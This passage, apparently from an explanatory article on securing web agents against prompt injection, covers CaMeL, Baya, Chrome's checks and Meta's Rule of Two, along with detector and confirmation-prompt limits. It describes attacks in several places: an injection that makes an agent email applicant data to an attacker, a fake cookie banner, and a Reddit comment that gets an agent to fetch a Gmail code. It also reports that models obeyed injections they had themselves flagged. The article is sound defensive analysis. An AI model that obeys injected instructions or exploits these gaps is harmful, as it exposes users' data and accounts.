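What a detector misses also depends on the form in which it receives the page. GPT-5.4 nano missed about 10% of attacks in the accessibility tree but about 75% in screenshots. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks with the text form that worked best for it, and 88% if an alarm in any of the three forms counted. Counting any alarm would also include the false alarms from all three forms.

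In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page isn't. A detector could also learn to treat that mismatch as a warning sign, which wouldn't help against an attacker who writes in the page's language.

A model that can detect an injection may still obey it. Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it when asked only to classify the page. Similarly, agents in ScamWorld fell for scams they could identify. It is therefore safer to run the detector separately and have ordinary software stop the agent when the detector flags an injection.

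Adaptive attackers have beaten many published filters, and adapting injections also makes them more effective against the models themselves. In a sandboxed test of 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. With up to 64 attempts per task, adapted versions succeeded in 31% of tasks on Claude Sonnet 5, 65% on GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% on the other five models.

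### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is a design that limits what an attacker can achieve even if an injection fools a model. Google DeepMind published it in 2025, in Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and has tools and one that reads untrusted text without tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the sales report, and says that Bob's address is in the last email they received.

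1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it, fetches the report and sends the report to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label recording where it came from and who may read it.
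3. The second model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email. It also fetches the report and labels it with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the recipient is someone the user trusts with the report, it sends the report. Otherwise, it blocks the action or asks the user.

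If an attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to delete the user's files, the second model might try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The planning model never receives the instruction, so it can't add a deletion to the program.

The attacker could instead get the second model to return the attacker's own address. This would have worked against Willison's original design, because the program would still follow the steps the user asked for, but with the wrong recipient. CaMeL's labels are meant to catch this at step 5, but they only show that the address came from an email, not that it belongs to Bob. If Bob isn't on a trusted list, the user has to decide whether to allow the action.

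Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison is "deeply nervous" about any system that expects users to do this.

The policies apply only when the program calls a tool, so a long task can fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks some rules before the program starts. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeLoT maps the possible paths through the program and looks for one that disconnects the computer without approval. If it finds one, it reports the path to the planning model, which can add the missing approval step. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

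### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, but that prompt injection is not fully solved. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues later divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent.

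No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in that test, even without CaMeL. But adapted attacks succeeded against the same model in 65% of the tasks in BrowseSafe++, so the AgentDojo attacks were probably just weaker. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so it should be harder to get past by rewording one.

All the remaining successful attacks exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read a database containing an injection and gave the results to a coordinating agent. The coordinator put the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planning model treated everything it received as its user's request, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The attack worked even though each agent was secure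 by CaMeL's rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool. With this change, no attack succeeded in 949 runs on each model.

On 112 tasks from another test, AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered the average rate by another 3.2 points. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add detailed descriptions of those outputs to get reasonable results.

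They also ran CaMeL without security policies, so their tests don't measure how well the labels protect data or how often a policy would block legitimate tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings.

### Why the web is the hard case

CaMeL can plan ahead because a tool for sending email always does the same thing, but the effect of a click depends on the page. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that a click in the same place could open a product, buy it or delete it, and that the next buttons may appear only after the first click. In the restaurant booking, a planning model without access to the page has no information about where the seven o'clock slot is or what form comes after it.

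In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write a program in advance, with many branches meant to cover every likely page. A second model looked at the screen to answer questions such as whether a cookie banner was visible. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. About half of each program was for situations that didn't arise.

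They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction. The restricted agent solved 28% of them on its first attempt, and 57% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. To get the higher figure in practice, the user would need a reliable way to pick the successful attempt.

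Attacks that used false page data also still worked. The researchers put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement. The program already had a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the second model found the fake one and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. The attacker got the agent to follow an existing branch without changing the program, much as LoginTrap used an ordinary login step.

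*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a different approach, an agent called Baya that replaces clicks with named operations, such as adding a product to the basket. The team prepared a list of these operations by hand for each test site. The planning model writes its program from the user's request and the list before the agent opens the live site. If the program fails, the planning model gets only a restricted error report, because an ordinary error message could contain an attacker's text.

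| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate in tests | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 |
| Ordinary agent with a browser and site operations | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 |
| Ordinary agent with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 |

More restricted agents don't usually complete more tasks. The prepared operations explain part of Baya's advantage, since they also helped the ordinary agent. When both agents had them, Baya still did 11 points better, though it took nearly four times as long.

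Preparing a site takes a lot of work. For example, one shop's documentation listed product options as optional, but adding clothes to the basket failed without a size and colour. Baya can't use a site that nobody has prepared, so it couldn't just go to a restaurant's own page and book a table. It also isn't designed to stop a seller's text from influencing which product the agent buys.

A fixed plan also can't handle some requests, such as telling an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. Piet and colleagues found no tasks like this in WebArena, the set of website tasks that Baya's test was based on, but real users may well ask for them. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that proposes accepting this limitation, with designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

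### Chrome's checks on actions and sites

The planning model in Google's Chrome agent reads web pages and chooses each action as it goes, rather than following a plan fixed in advance, so an injection can still fool it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several checks around that model.

One of Chrome's defenses is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page's text, so injected instructions can't reach it directly. After repeated vetoes, the agent can return control to the user.

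CaMeL partly inspired this design, but the critic gives a weaker guarantee because it only works if it judges each action correctly. False data could be a particular problem, as it was for AlignmentCheck, a similar check that Choi and colleagues tested.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. In the full design, the agent can read from one set of sites and click or type on a smaller set. A separate check, which web content can't reach, decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. Another rule lets the model open only known public addresses, which stops it from putting stolen text into a web address.

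In the first attack on Comet, a Reddit comment made the agent fetch a login code from Gmail. An agent summarizing a Reddit page has no reason to open Gmail, so Chrome's site check should block that access. The check would help less in the restaurant booking if the agent needed the user's mail for a confirmation, because Gmail would then be relevant to the task.

Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act, with no separate set for sites it could read. That may be why Chrome with Gemini could still read an iframe from another site when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026. In August, Berschadski (2026) described the same main protections in *Future Mode Part 2* and said that Chrome's history now marks pages the agent visited in the background. Neither Google post gives an attack success rate, so it is hard to tell how much each check contributes.

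### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers who can't build something like CaMeL can use a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The rule draws on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also covers harmful actions that don't send data out.

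Under this rule, a research agent can browse freely and fill in forms if its browser isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. A travel agent that reads the web and knows the user's private details needs confirmation before it books or pays. Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change during a session. For example, an agent can browse first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

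An AI browser with access to the user's accounts normally has all three properties, so the rule requires supervision. Removing one property doesn't prevent every harm, since a logged-out agent could still submit a false booking or post spam. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences and recommends combining it with other protections.

### Confirmation prompts and user fatigue

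All these designs sometimes let the user decide whether to proceed. Chrome asks before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read. The agent also tries to pause before a purchase, a message or another consequential action. Chrome checks for sensitive sites against a fixed list, but it can rely on a model to recognize consequential actions, so it could miss one.

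Users who see too many prompts may approve them without reading. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Meta also says its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Restricting the agent more tightly can help by leaving fewer decisions to the user. CaMeL, for instance, doesn't need to prompt the user about a recipient they already trust.

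The confirmation prompt also has to show what will happen, which it failed to do in the "Buy Now" attack on Claude in Chrome and the WhatsApp attack on Cursor. It would be safer if ordinary software wrote the prompt from the actual action, with the recipient, price and data fully visible.

Even a clear prompt helps only if the user can judge the request. Someone who asked the agent to find Bob's address may not know whether the address in the prompt is right.
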